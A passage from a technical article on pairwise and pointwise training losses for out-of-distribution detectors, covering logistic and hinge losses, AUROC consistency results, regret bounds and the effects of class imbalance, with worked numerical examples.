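It comes from the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, published in 1952. Here the model gives the probability of the correct order as σ(βd), where σ is the logistic function, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. By the chain rule,

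φ′(d) = −βe^(−βd) / (1 + e^(−βd)) = −β / (1 + e^(βd)) = −βσ(−βd).

The force is w(d) = βσ(−βd). It approaches β for badly misordered pairs, equals β/2 for tied pairs and approaches zero for well-separated ones. He et al. derive these limits, but elsewhere in the same appendix they state that the force is greatest at d = 0. The limits are right, and the force changes fastest at d = 0 but is not greatest there.

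He and colleagues call β a temperature, but it works like the inverse of the T in the energy score, since a larger β makes the loss more sensitive to small differences. Multiplying β by ten has the same effect on the loss as multiplying every score by ten. In their main experiments β is 0.1, so even pairs that are already far apart contribute to the gradient. A pair with d = 10 gets more than half the gradient of a tied pair.

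It might seem that a very large β would turn the loss into the misordering count. He and colleagues describe the limit as a hard 0–1 penalty, but their own formula shows the loss of every misordered pair growing to infinity. Dividing by β gives a finite limit. For d ≥ 0, the loss is at most log 2, so after the division it tends to zero. For d < 0,

log(1 + e^(−βd)) / β = −d + log(1 + e^(βd)) / β,

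and the last term is at most (log 2)/β. The limit is therefore max(0, −d), a hinge loss with no margin. It still depends on the size of a mistake: a pair misordered by 0.8 costs eight times as much as one misordered by 0.1, although both count the same for AUROC.

In this limit, A and C have a loss of zero and B has a loss of 0.05, so B now comes last. But a detector that gives every input the same score also has a loss of zero, even though its AUROC is 0.5. At any finite β, this detector has a loss of log 2 per pair, and separating the pairs would reduce it.

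### Fixing the level of the scores

If a network's last layer adds a constant to every score, that constant cancels out of every pair, so its gradient is always zero. The training data therefore don't determine the constant, and the overall level of the scores is arbitrary and can drift.

He and colleagues fix the level by adding a small penalty on the size of the scores,

λ × (mean of s(z)² over ID inputs + mean of s(x)² over OOD inputs).

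Shifting all scores by b changes the penalty but not the pairwise loss, so training moves b to the value that minimizes the penalty. Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives b = −(μ_ID + μ_OOD)/2, where the μs are the two mean scores before the shift. This puts the midpoint between the class means at zero. For A, the shift subtracts 0.5 from every score, which puts all the ID inputs below zero and all the OOD inputs above it. But zero is not always a good threshold. For C, the shift subtracts 12.875, which leaves three of the four OOD inputs far below zero.

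The penalty also limits how far the scores can spread. With a perfectly ranked set such as A, spreading the scores further always lowers the logistic loss, so without a penalty the best scores would be infinitely far apart. He and colleagues argue that the penalty does not affect the optimal ranking. This is certainly true of the shift of the scores, but a strong penalty also pulls scores together while the pairwise loss pushes them apart. In their experiments, too large a λ lowered AUROC on all three kinds of distribution shift they tested.

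### The cost of comparing all pairs

A training set with 100,000 ID and 100,000 OOD inputs has ten billion pairs. On an old laptop, Rust and Hocking could compute a pairwise loss and its gradient by brute force for only about a thousand inputs in one second.

The usual solution is to compare only the pairs within each batch. With 256 inputs of each kind, a batch has 65,536 pairs, and computing their score differences takes little time compared with running the network on the 512 inputs. If each step draws a random batch, the average gradient over its pairs is an unbiased estimate of the gradient over all pairs. But this estimate is noisier than one from 65,536 independent pairs, because each input appears in 256 pairs.

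A batch with inputs from only one class has no pairs. If one input in a thousand is OOD, a random batch of 50 contains an OOD input only about 5% of the time. When Rust and Hocking trained image classifiers on data this uneven, their loss worked best with batch sizes of 500 and 1,000 on two of three datasets. Developers who supply their own outliers can avoid the problem by drawing equal numbers of in-distribution and OOD inputs, as He and colleagues do.

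Some losses can be summed over all pairs without visiting each one. The exponential loss is the simplest case, because e^(−(s(x) − s(z))) = e^(−s(x)) × e^(s(z)). The sum over all pairs is therefore the sum of e^(−s(x)) over OOD inputs multiplied by the sum of e^(s(z)) over ID inputs. *An Efficient Boosting Algorithm for Combining Preferences* (Freund, Iyer and colleagues, 2003) uses this factorisation in RankBoost, the algorithm that Cortes and Mohri later tested. After each round, RankBoost gives more weight to the pairs that its latest simple rule misordered. Freund and colleagues first presented the algorithm in 1998, with movie recommendations as an example.

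The squared hinge loss takes a sort. For a fixed OOD input, the loss of an active pair is a quadratic function of the ID score:

(c − s(x) + s(z))² = s(z)² + 2(c − s(x))s(z) + (c − s(x))².

Adding such quadratics only requires adding their three coefficients. Rust and Hocking add c to each ID score, sort all the inputs together by score and go through them from lowest to highest. At each OOD input, they add its coefficients to three running totals. At each ID input, they evaluate the quadratic given by those totals, which covers exactly the OOD inputs that are too close to that ID input or misordered with it.

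For detector B with c = 1, the totals are 1, 1.8 and 0.81 after the OOD input at 0.1, so each of the three ID inputs at 0 adds 0.81 to the sum. After the three OOD inputs at 1, the totals are 4, 1.8 and 0.81, so the ID input at 0.9 adds 4 × 0.81 + 1.8 × 0.9 + 0.81 = 5.67. The sum is 3 × 0.81 + 5.67 = 8.1, the same as adding the losses of all 16 pairs directly.

With sorting, the computation time for n inputs grows as n log n instead of n², and Rust and Hocking could process about a million inputs in one second. Sorting also works for the plain hinge loss, according to *Directly and Efficiently Optimizing Prediction Error and AUC of Linear Classifiers* (2018).

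### The min-max form and the AUC margin loss

The squared loss needs no sorting. Yuan, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Large-scale Robust Deep AUC Maximization*, write its average over all pairs as

variance of OOD scores + variance of ID scores + (c − g)²,

where g is the mean OOD score minus the mean ID score. For B, the terms are 0.152, 0.152 and 0.2025, which add up to 0.506.

The last term is awkward in small batches. Squaring an estimate of c − g from a few inputs gives too large a value on average, because the estimation error gets squared as well. Earlier work by Ying and colleagues (2016) avoids this with the identity

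u² = max over α of (2αu − α²).

Here u is c − g, and α is an extra number that training adjusts to increase the objective while it adjusts the network to decrease it, hence the name "min-max". Two more numbers track the class means. When these three numbers are fixed, the objective is an average over single inputs, so a batch doesn't need to contain both classes.

In this form, the pairwise loss resembles a pointwise one. When the three extra numbers are at their best values, the gradient for each input is that of a squared error with a moving target. The target is the mean ID score plus c for OOD inputs and the mean OOD score minus c for ID inputs.

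For detector C, this is worse than pointwise squared error. The score of 100 raises the mean OOD score to 25.75, so with c = 1 the target for ID inputs is 24.75. If each score moves 5% of the way to its target, the ID scores rise from 0 to 1.24 and pass the three OOD scores that stay at 1, which lowers AUROC from 1 to 0.25. With fixed targets of 0 and 1, the same kind of step could not have reversed any pair.

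Yuan and colleagues describe a milder version of this problem, in which well-separated pairs move back towards each other. Their AUC margin loss requires α to be at least zero, which replaces the last term with max(0, c − g)². Once the class means are more than c apart, this term is zero and each score moves only towards the mean of its own class. The scores of C's ID inputs then stay at 0, and those of its three OOD inputs at 1 rise.

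The AUC margin loss differs from the pairwise squared hinge loss because it applies the squared hinge to the class means and keeps the two variances. C's pairwise squared hinge loss is zero, but its AUC margin loss is about 1,838, all from the spread among OOD scores. Zhu and colleagues call such losses composite and also test versions that replace the squared hinge on the means with a plain hinge or a logistic loss.

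## Does minimising a pairwise loss maximise AUROC?

A detector whose mean hinge loss is zero has a perfect AUROC, because this loss is an upper bound on the share of misordered pairs. But the loss can be zero only if some scorer separates every ID input from every OOD input. When the two distributions overlap, the lowest possible loss is positive, and the scorer that reaches it may not have the highest possible AUROC.

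Gao and Zhou (2012), in *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization*, study which losses avoid this problem. They call a loss consistent with AUC if, for every distribution and every sequence of scorers, the AUROC approaches its maximum whenever the expected loss approaches its minimum. The minimum and maximum are over all possible scorers, so the definition does not account for small datasets, imperfect training or networks that cannot represent the best scorer.

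### The best possible order

Suppose a and b are two inputs that can each come from either distribution. The chance of randomly drawing a as an OOD input and b as an ID input is proportional to η(a)(1 − η(b)), where η(x) is the probability that x is OOD. The chance of the reverse is proportional to η(b)(1 − η(a)). The first expression minus the second is η(a) − η(b), so the input with the higher η should get the higher score to maximise AUROC. Giving both inputs the same score loses half of that difference.

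Using η(x) itself as the score makes the right choice for every pair at once, so no scorer can have a higher AUROC. Any strictly increasing function of η does equally well, as Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis (2008), in *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics*, also note. If p is the share of OOD inputs in the mixture, the best AUROC is

½ + E|η(x) − η(x′)| / (4p(1 − p)),

where x and x′ are independent draws from the mixture.

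*On Theoretically Optimal Ranking Functions in Bipartite Ranking* (Uematsu and Lee, 2011) derives the same order from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which implies that the best test at any false-alarm rate thresholds the ratio of the OOD density to the ID density at x. For any p, η increases with this ratio, so adding more outliers from the same distribution changes η but not the best order.

### A counterexample for the hinge loss

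This example has three equally likely inputs, with η = 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7. The table compares two ways of scoring them under the hinge loss with a margin of 1. The weights are the products from the previous argument, with their common factor divided out.

| Inputs | Weight if the later one is OOD | Weight if the earlier one is OOD | Loss for scores (0, 0, 1) | Loss for scores (−1, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
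| 1 and 2 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Total | | | 1.04 | 1.06 |

The correctly ordered scores (−1, 0, 1) have the higher loss. Separating inputs 1 and 2 lowers the loss on that pair by 0.10, but it also widens the gap between inputs 1 and 3 from 1 to 2. The wider gap adds 0.12 to the loss, because input 1 is sometimes OOD when input 3 is ID, and the hinge loss for that case keeps growing with the gap.

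The scores (0, 0, 1) are the minimiser, up to a constant added to all three. The loss is convex, so we only need to check small changes, and all of them raise the loss. For example, lowering the score of input 1 by a small amount u adds 0.02u to the loss.

To get AUROC, we also need the draws in which the same input appears once as OOD and once as ID. Their weights are 0.24, 0.25 and 0.21, and each counts as a tie. The correct order gives

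(0.30 + 0.42 + 0.35 + 0.35) / 2.24 ≈ 0.634.

Giving inputs 1 and 2 the same score replaces the 0.30 with 0.25, which lowers AUROC to 1.37/2.24 ≈ 0.612. These scores therefore minimise the hinge loss without maximising AUROC.

These values are one instance of Gao and Zhou's algebraic counterexample. For any two inputs with different η strictly between 0 and 1, the expected hinge loss is lowest when their scores differ by exactly the margin, here 1. Three such inputs would need s₂ − s₁ = 1, s₃ − s₂ = 1 and s₃ − s₁ = 1, but the first two equations make the last difference 2. A rule that compared two inputs directly would avoid this conflict, but a detector has to give each input a single score.

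The tie does not always occur. Lowering the first η from 0.4 to 0.35 makes (−1, 0, 1) the minimiser. If at most two values of η lie strictly between 0 and 1, the hinge loss can satisfy every pair, and its minimiser always ranks correctly.

### How much the ties cost

Uematsu and Lee proved the hinge result independently, and Gao and Zhou credit them for it. Uematsu and Lee also showed that if there are finitely many inputs and the hinge minimiser is unique up to a constant, it never reverses the best order, but the scores of neighbouring inputs in that order differ by 0 or 1. For continuous inputs, they showed that scorers with whole-number values can get arbitrarily close to the lowest hinge loss.

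They calculated the drop in AUROC for two overlapping bell curves with standard deviation 1, one centred at 1 (corresponding to OOD inputs) and one at −1 (ID inputs). Ranking inputs by x is optimal and gives an AUROC of 0.921. Minimising the hinge loss instead produces a step function. One step function that nearly minimises this loss gives all inputs between 0 and about 0.76 the same score. These ties lower AUROC to 0.911, a drop of about one percentage point even with unlimited data.

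A second experiment, on film ratings, shows how much the model matters. Uematsu and Lee trained scorers to rank high ratings above low ones, using information about the film and the viewer. With a million training pairs and all the variables, scorers built from simple yes-or-no rules had an average AUROC of 0.616 with the exponential loss and 0.591 with the hinge loss. Scorers built from smooth functions had averages of 0.614 and 0.620. The smooth functions had largely removed the steps, and the hinge loss no longer had a disadvantage.

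### Losses that reach the best order

Gao and Zhou prove that a pairwise loss φ(d) is consistent with AUC if it is convex, differentiable and non-increasing, with a negative slope at d = 0. The logistic, exponential and squared hinge losses meet these conditions. The version of the logistic loss in He et al. also meets them for any positive β, although the theorem does not cover the penalty they add.

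One way to understand the proof is that each pair pushes the score of its OOD input up and the score of its in-distribution input down. At the minimum, these pushes must balance on every input. Suppose input a has a higher η than input b but its score is no higher. Because a is OOD more often, it is pushed up more often, and convexity means that these pushes are at least as strong as those on b. It is also pushed down less often and no more strongly. The pushes cannot balance on both inputs, so these scores cannot minimise the loss.

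This argument does not apply to the hinge loss, because the hinge loss has a corner at the margin. In the counterexample, input 2 receives a stronger upward push than input 1, but both score exactly one margin below input 3. If input 2's score rises at all, it comes within the margin of input 3's score, and a new downward push outweighs the upward one.

Gao and Zhou restore consistency by replacing the corner with a piece of a parabola between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, for any small ε > 0. On the three inputs, the minimiser then scores input 2 higher than input 1 by 4ε/3. With ε = 0.01, the gap is only 0.013, but it raises AUROC from 0.612 to 0.634. Consistency therefore doesn't measure how clearly the scorer separates inputs, and one loss can be consistent while an almost identical one is not.

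The squared hinge loss separates these inputs more clearly. It also cannot be minimised on all three pairs at once, because the separate minima are at differences of 0.20, 0.40 and 0.56, and the first two do not add up to the third. Its overall minimiser still preserves the order, with differences of 0.185, 0.385 and 0.570.

The theorem does not cover the plain squared loss, (1 − d)², because it increases again beyond the margin, but this loss still ranks correctly at its minimum. Each score is then a weighted average of the two moving targets described earlier, the mean ID score plus 1 and the mean OOD score minus 1. The first target is higher and its weight grows with η, so the score rises with η. By contrast, Gao and Zhou show that the absolute loss, |1 − d|, which has a corner at the margin, is inconsistent.

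These results differ from those for ordinary classification, where minimising a convex loss with a negative slope at zero also minimises the error rate. Such a loss is called a calibrated surrogate loss, and the hinge loss meets this condition. Gao and Zhou show that the condition is necessary but not sufficient for AUROC, because the scores that suit one pair constrain all the others.

The consistency proof has a gap when inputs are continuous. It assumes that if a scorer ranks any inputs in the wrong order, its loss exceeds the minimum by at least some fixed amount. This is reasonable for finitely many inputs, but over a continuous range a scorer can misorder a very rare group of inputs and still have a loss close to the minimum. For the logistic and exponential losses, a different argument closes the gap.

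### How close is close enough?

Training never reaches the exact minimum, so it matters how much AUROC can fall short when the loss is nearly minimal. A scorer's regret is the gap between its expected loss and the lowest one possible, and its AUROC regret is the gap between the best AUROC and its own. Gao and Zhou give the bounds

AUROC regret ≤ 2√(logistic regret)

and

AUROC regret ≤ √(exponential regret).

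The constant in the exponential bound is too small when both regrets are averaged over pairs of one OOD and one ID input, as they are defined. Suppose three equally likely inputs have η = 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and a scorer gives them almost equal scores in the reverse order. Its AUROC is 0.411 and the best possible is 0.589, so its AUROC regret is 0.178. Its exponential loss is almost exactly 1 and the lowest possible is 0.973, so the bound would limit the AUROC regret to 0.164.

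Multiplying by √2 repairs the bound, and the same constant works for the logistic loss:

AUROC regret ≤ √(2 × regret).

To see why, suppose that exactly one of two inputs is OOD, and let q be the probability that it is the one with the higher η. Misordering the inputs lowers their expected contribution to AUROC by 2q − 1. With the logistic loss, a scorer that misorders or ties them has an expected loss of at least log 2, while the lowest possible is −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q). The difference is at least (2q − 1)²/2. With the exponential loss, the difference is at least 1 − 2√(q(1 − q)), which is also no smaller than (2q − 1)²/2. Averaging over all pairs gives the bound, because the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares.

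This argument needs a single scorer that is ideal for every pair. The logistic loss has one because its preferred score difference is

log[η(x)/(1 − η(x))] − log[η(z)/(1 − η(z))].

Scoring each input by its log-odds produces all these differences at once. For the exponential loss, the ideal scores are half as large.

Because the bound depends on the square root of the regret, the logistic regret must be at most 0.00005 to guarantee that AUROC is within 0.01 of its best value. Developers usually cannot check whether the regret is this small, because the lowest possible loss depends on the unknown η.

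### When ID and OOD inputs never overlap

If every input is either certainly ID or certainly OOD, η is always 0 or 1 and the hinge loss ranks correctly at its minimum. Some scorer then has a hinge loss of zero and an AUROC of 1. Gao and Zhou show that in this case

AUROC regret ≤ hinge regret.

This is the earlier upper bound on misordered pairs, applied to the case where the best loss is zero, and it has no square root. For the logistic loss, the corresponding bound is the regret divided by log 2.

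Some detection tasks are close to this case. Chest X-rays and leg X-rays hardly overlap, so the hinge loss's inconsistency should not matter when telling them apart. Overlap is more likely when the OOD data differ in source rather than subject. For example, if the OOD data are chest X-rays from another hospital, many images could have come from either hospital.

Mistakes in the outlier data can also create overlap, but this doesn't necessarily hurt the hinge loss. Suppose 1% of the training outliers are ordinary ID images included at random. Every ID image then has the same small positive η and every real outlier has η = 1, so minimising the hinge loss still ranks them correctly. Ties can appear if some kinds of ID image are included more often than others, creating at least three intermediate values of η. If those values are all close to zero, the ties reduce AUROC only slightly.

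The information that the detector receives also matters. In Li and colleagues' network, the features of dogs overlapped with those of cats, so a detector that uses only these features must separate overlapping distributions, even though no photograph shows an animal that is both a dog and a cat.

Finally, the two classes can overlap in the population but not in the training set. If no image appears with both labels, a sufficiently flexible network can reach zero hinge loss and perfect AUROC on the training data. The theory of expected loss then does not determine how the network will rank new inputs in the overlap.

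### Models with limited flexibility

The guarantees so far compare a scorer with the best of all possible scorers. *Ranking with Abstention* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) examines which guarantees still hold when the model class is restricted, for example to linear functions or neural networks with bounded weights. Such models must give similar scores to inputs that are close together.

A scorer can have a hinge loss close to the minimum and still have an AUROC of 0. One example is the linear scorer s(x) = wx, with w between −1 and 1, applied to an ID input at 0 and an OOD input at 0.001. With w = 1, the order is correct and the hinge loss is 0.999. With w = −1, the order is wrong and the loss is 1.001. The regret is 0.002, but AUROC falls from 1 to 0. Moving the inputs closer together can make the regret arbitrarily small without changing the fall in AUROC.

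Mao and colleagues prove that this rules out any useful bound that holds for every distribution. If AUROC regret is at most f(loss regret), where f is non-decreasing and continuous at zero, then f must be at least ½ everywhere. The result covers the common pairwise losses, including the exponential, and holds even when every η is 0 or 1. It is consistent with the previous results, since fully minimising the hinge loss in the linear example still gives w = 1 and a perfect ranking. But unless we know more about the data, an almost minimal loss guarantees nothing about AUROC.

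Their remedy is to let the ranker abstain, for a fixed penalty, on pairs of inputs that are closer together than a chosen distance. This makes regret bounds possible again. In their test on CIFAR-10, where the task was to order images by class label, abstention lowered the average loss only slightly, from 8.33% to 8.25% at best.

*Mind the Gap* (2026), a paper on learning from preferences, derives a bound by assuming that every model in the class separates the scores of every pair by at least a fixed margin. An ordinary detector cannot meet this assumption over a continuous range of inputs, because its score changes gradually from one input to the next.

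## When pointwise training already gives the best ranking

Ranking inputs by η(x) gives the highest possible AUROC, so a pointwise loss that makes a model learn η(x) produces the best ranking without comparing pairs. Squared error and cross-entropy are both such losses, although He and colleagues criticise them as misaligned with AUROC. They can still be misaligned when the model can't learn η(x), for example because the model is too restricted or there is too little data.

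### Proper losses

Suppose a detector estimates that input x is OOD with probability q, while the true probability is η. Its expected squared error on that input is

η(1 − q)² + (1 − η)q² = η(1 − η) + (q − η)².

The detector can only change the last term, which is zero when q = η. For cross-entropy, the corresponding term is

η log(η/q) + (1 − η) log((1 − η)/(1 − q)),

which is also zero at q = η and positive everywhere else. A loss is proper if predicting η minimises its expected value, and strictly proper if no other prediction does equally well.

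The difference between proper and strictly proper losses matters for ranking. The error rate at a threshold of 0.5 is proper but not strictly proper, because any q on the same side of 0.5 as η does as well as η itself. If three inputs have η = 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, a detector that scores all of them 1 has the lowest possible error rate but an AUROC of 0.5. *Bipartite Ranking through Minimization of Univariate Loss* (Kotłowski, Dembczyński and Hüllermeier, 2011) uses this kind of argument to show that a nearly minimal error rate does not guarantee that AUROC is close to its best value. The pointwise hinge loss of an ordinary support vector machine has the same problem, since its minimiser gives one score to all inputs with η above 0.5 and another to all those below.

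The pairwise hinge loss failed on three inputs with η = 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7. Minimising squared error on the same inputs gives each one a score equal to its η, and therefore the best possible AUROC.

### Agarwal's bound

A trained model only approximates η(x), so the next step is to work out how much AUROC an approximation can lose. Agarwal (2014), in *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Bipartite Ranking via Strongly Proper Losses*, answers this for losses that penalise errors in q at least quadratically. A loss is λ-strongly proper if, on every input,

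regret at x ≥ (λ/2)(q − η)².

With p as the share of OOD inputs in the mixture, the theorem is

AUROC regret ≤ √2 / (p(1 − p)√λ) × √(pointwise regret).

The proof has four steps.

1. Misordering two inputs x and x′ costs AUROC in proportion to |η(x) − η(x′)|, and a tie costs half as much. Averaged over independent draws from the mixture, the AUROC regret is 1/(2p(1 − p)) times the mean of these costs.
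2. Suppose η(x) > η(x′) but q(x) ≤ q(x′). The estimates can only be in this order if their errors together cover the gap, so η(x) − η(x′) ≤ |q(x) − η(x)| + |q(x′) − η(x′)|. Averaging over both inputs gives AUROC regret ≤ E|q − η| / (p(1 − p)).
3. The mean absolute error is at most the square root of the mean squared error.
4. Strong properness limits the mean squared error to 2/λ times the pointwise regret.

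If η is again 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, and the model estimates 0.46, 0.44 and 0.7, it swaps the first two inputs, which lowers AUROC by 0.045. Step 2 limits the drop in AUROC to 0.161, and the full bound for squared error limits it to 0.197. The bound is loose here because it allows for every estimation error to contribute to a misordering, while in practice most errors don't change the order.

Agarwal finds λ from the second derivative of the lowest expected loss on an input, as a function of η. For the logistic loss, which is cross-entropy applied to an unrestricted score, this function is −η log η − (1 − η) log(1 − η). The absolute value of its second derivative is 1/(η(1 − η)), which is at least 4, so λ = 4. For squared loss, Agarwal uses labels of −1 and 1 and scores between them. A score s then corresponds to q = (s + 1)/2, the regret on an input is 4(q − η)², and λ = 8.

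The larger λ doesn't make squared loss better for ranking. With labels of 0 and 1, the same predictions have a quarter of the loss, and λ is 2 instead of 8. These changes cancel, so in both cases the bound is √(mean of (q − η)²) / (p(1 − p)).

A faster rate is possible if the values of η are spread out. Agarwal assumes that the probability of drawing an input whose η is within t of any given value is at most a constant times t^α, with α between 0 and 1. The exponent on the regret then improves from 1/2 towards 2/3 as α approaches 1. This assumption does not hold when ID and OOD inputs never overlap, because η is then always 0 or 1 and many inputs have exactly the same value.

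### When OOD inputs are rare

Agarwal's bound gets looser as the class sizes become more unequal, because of the factor p(1 − p). The table shows this factor's effect for the logistic loss.

| Share of OOD inputs, p | Multiplier on √regret | Regret that guarantees AUROC within 0.01 of the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.83 | 12.5 millionths |
| 0.1 | 7.86 | 1.6 millionths |
| 0.05 | 14.9 | 0.45 millionths |
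| 0.01 | 71.4 | 0.02 millionths |

Lowering p from 0.5 to 0.01 multiplies the bound by about 25, so the regret must be about 640 times smaller to give the same guarantee.

Part of this deterioration is real. Suppose the classes never overlap, a fraction p of inputs are OOD, and a detector gives every input the OOD probability p. Its AUROC is 0.5 for any p, but its cross-entropy regret falls from 0.693 at p = 0.5 to 0.056 at p = 0.01, because few OOD inputs contribute to the average loss. A low loss on very uneven data is therefore weak evidence of a good ranking.

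Kotłowski and colleagues avoid the factor by balancing the loss. They weight each OOD input by 1/(2p) and each ID input by 1/(2(1 − p)), so that both classes contribute equally. For the logistic loss, they show that a scorer's pairwise regret is at most twice its balanced pointwise regret. Since AUROC regret is at most √(2 × pairwise regret), this gives

AUROC regret ≤ 2√(balanced logistic regret)

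for any p. Agarwal objects that a learning algorithm can't minimise the balanced loss exactly, because p is unknown and has to be estimated from the data. This objection has less force for OOD detectors, since developers who supply their own training outliers choose p themselves. Drawing equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs, as He and colleagues do, has the same effect on the expected loss as balancing.

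*Consistent Multilabel Ranking through Univariate Loss Minimization* (Dembczyński, Kotłowski and Hüllermeier, 2012) bounds an unnormalised ranking regret by √2 times the square root of the ordinary, unbalanced logistic regret. Dividing the ranking regret by 2p(1 − p) converts it to AUROC regret, and the resulting bound is exactly Agarwal's for the logistic loss. The paper mainly studies a related problem, ranking the possible labels of a single item. For that problem, pointwise logistic and exponential losses are consistent, whereas Gao and Zhou had shown that the usual pairwise versions are not.

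A simpler bound uses the loss itself, which developers can measure, instead of the regret. If an OOD input's score before the logistic function is no higher than an ID input's, their cross-entropies add up to at least 2 log 2. Averaging over pairs gives

1 − AUROC ≤ balanced cross-entropy / log 2.

A balanced cross-entropy of 0.05 therefore guarantees an AUROC of at least 0.928. Kotłowski and colleagues give a more general version with a constant twice as large. Like the hinge bound, it is most useful when the classes barely overlap.

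### The same ideal scores

Pointwise and pairwise logistic losses have almost the same ideal solution. For the pointwise loss, the expected derivative with respect to the score z is σ(z) − η(x), where σ is the logistic function. It is zero when

z = log[η(x) / (1 − η(x))],

the log-odds of η(x). As noted earlier, log-odds scores also give the pairwise logistic loss its ideal difference for every pair, because the odds that x rather than x′ is the OOD input are the odds for x divided by the odds for x′. Adding any constant to all the scores leaves these differences unchanged. With the constant β in He and colleagues' loss, the ideal scores are 1/β times the log-odds plus a constant. At their β of 0.1, this stretches the scores by a factor of ten but leaves the ranking unchanged.

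Menon and Williamson (2016), in *Bipartite Ranking*, place this result in a general account of bipartite ranking, the task of ranking items from one class above items from another. They also show the converse, that a perfect ranker becomes a perfect probability estimator once each score is replaced by the actual share of OOD inputs among inputs with that score. Ordinary classification is easier than ranking or probability estimation because it only requires knowing whether η is above or below 0.5.

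Menon and Williamson also show which pairwise losses have ideal scores given by a fixed function of η. Among strictly proper losses with a smooth conversion between scores and probabilities, these are the losses that convert scores to probabilities with a logistic function, possibly rescaled, such as the logistic and exponential losses. For losses such as the squared hinge, the ideal scores still increase with η, but their spacing depends on the whole data distribution.

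With unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent the log-odds, pointwise cross-entropy and the pairwise logistic loss therefore give the same ranking at their minima. The pointwise loss also fixes the level of the scores, as He et al. point out, but this extra requirement does not conflict with the best ranking.

### Detectors that mix η with class probabilities

A detector trained with a proper loss may still rank by something other than η, if its score isn't the probability that the loss teaches it. Outlier Exposure, with its uniform targets for outliers, is an example. Since cross-entropy is proper, the ideal prediction for each of the K classes is the average of the ID and outlier targets:

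(1 − η(x)) × P(class | x, ID) + η(x)/K.

The detector's score is the negative of the largest of these values, so it depends both on η and on how clearly the input belongs to one ID class. With K = 10, an ambiguous image with η = 0.1 and a highest ID class probability of 0.5 has a maximum softmax probability of 0.46. A clear image with η = 0.4 and a highest ID class probability of 0.95 has a maximum softmax probability of 0.61. The detector therefore ranks the ambiguous image as more OOD-like, although the clear image is four times as likely to be OOD. A separate output for η would fix this without adding pairs to the training.

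*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) argues that many methods trained with OOD data estimate combinations of the same core quantities. Its experiments on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, compare Outlier Exposure with a classifier that has an extra "background" class for outliers. Scoring images by the background classifier's estimated probability that they are ID gave an AUROC of 99.9% on OpenImages, the source of the training outliers, compared with 99.5% for Outlier Exposure. Averaged over six other test sets, Outlier Exposure did better, with 90.2% compared with 88.5%. Combining the background classifier's ID probability with its class probabilities raised its average to 90.2% as well.

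This is consistent with the theory, under which ranking by η is guaranteed to be best only for the outlier distribution that defines η. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the ID probability alone reached 61.0%, compared with 75.5% for Outlier Exposure, but on house numbers it reached 97.2%, compared with 89.6%.

The energy-based fine-tuning of Liu and colleagues is closer to ranking by η. If a is their bound for ID energies and b the higher one for OOD energies, the expected loss between the bounds is (1 − η)(E − a)² + η(b − E)², which is lowest at

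E = (1 − η)a + ηb.

This energy increases with η, so the loss favours the best ranking. The classification loss trained alongside it can still move the energies away from these values, because both losses use the same logits.

### A linear scorer on uneven classes

The guarantees for pointwise losses can fail when the model can't represent η(x). A two-feature example shows how this interacts with class imbalance. ID inputs follow a Gaussian centred at (0, 0), with variance 1 in the first feature and 9 in the second. OOD inputs follow a Gaussian centred at (2, 2), with variance 9 in the first feature and 1 in the second. The scorer is linear, s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b.

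The score difference between a random OOD input and a random ID input is then Gaussian. Its mean is 2(w₁ + w₂). The variances of the two classes add up to 10 in each feature, so its variance is 10(w₁² + w₂²). AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

AUROC = Φ(2(w₁ + w₂) / √(10(w₁² + w₂²))),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. The fraction is largest when w₁ = w₂, where it equals 4/√20 ≈ 0.894. The best AUROC for a linear scorer is therefore Φ(0.894) ≈ 0.814.

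Least squares, the pointwise squared error of a linear scorer, doesn't always find these weights. Let δ = (2, 2) be the difference between the class means, and let

W = (1 − p)Σ_ID + pΣ_OOD

be the average covariance matrix within the classes. The equations for the least-squares weights are

(W + p(1 − p)δδᵀ)w = p(1 − p)δ.

The term δδᵀw is a multiple of δ, so moving it to the right-hand side leaves that side proportional to δ, and w is therefore proportional to W⁻¹δ. Because W is diagonal here, each weight is proportional to 2 divided by the corresponding average variance.

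With balanced data, both average variances are 5, so the weights are equal and AUROC is 0.814. With 95% ID data, they are

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 9 = 1.4

and

0.95 × 9 + 0.05 × 1 = 8.6.

The first weight is now 8.6/1.4 ≈ 6.1 times the second, which gives an AUROC of Φ(0.726) ≈ 0.766. Least squares puts more weight on the first feature because ID inputs vary little in it. OOD inputs vary a lot in it, but there are too few of them to affect the weights much.

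Pairwise squared loss avoids this problem. Its expected value with margin c is

10(w₁² + w₂²) + (c − 2(w₁ + w₂))²,

which doesn't contain p. For any given sum of the weights, the first term is smallest when they are equal, so AUROC is 0.814 at every class proportion. Balancing the pointwise loss gives the same result, because it replaces p with 0.5 in W.

| Training method | Share of OOD inputs | w₁/w₂ | AUROC |
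|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 50% | 1 | 0.814 |
| Least squares | 5% | 6.1 | 0.766 |
| Least squares | 1% | 8.3 | 0.759 |
| Balanced least squares | any | 1 | 0.814 |
| Pairwise squared loss | any | 1 | 0.814 |

A more flexible scorer gains much more than balancing does. The log-odds in this example are

(4/9)[(x₁ + 0.25)² − (x₂ − 2.25)²] + log(p/(1 − p)).

Ranking by this expression gives an AUROC of about 0.936. The share of OOD inputs affects only the constant at the end. Logistic regression on the two features and their squares can represent this expression, so with enough data it learns the best ranking at any p, without pairs or reweighting. Restricting the scorer to a linear function lowers AUROC by 0.122, and training that linear function on 95% ID data lowers it by another 0.048.

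### When pairing changes nothing

The agreement between balanced least squares and pairwise squared loss is not special to Gaussian data. It holds for any model that can rescale its scores and add a constant to them, such as a network with a linear last layer. Let g be the difference between the class means of the scores and V the sum of their variances within the classes. With the best scale and constant, the balanced squared error is

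V / (4V + 2g²),

and the pairwise squared loss is

c²V / (V + g²).

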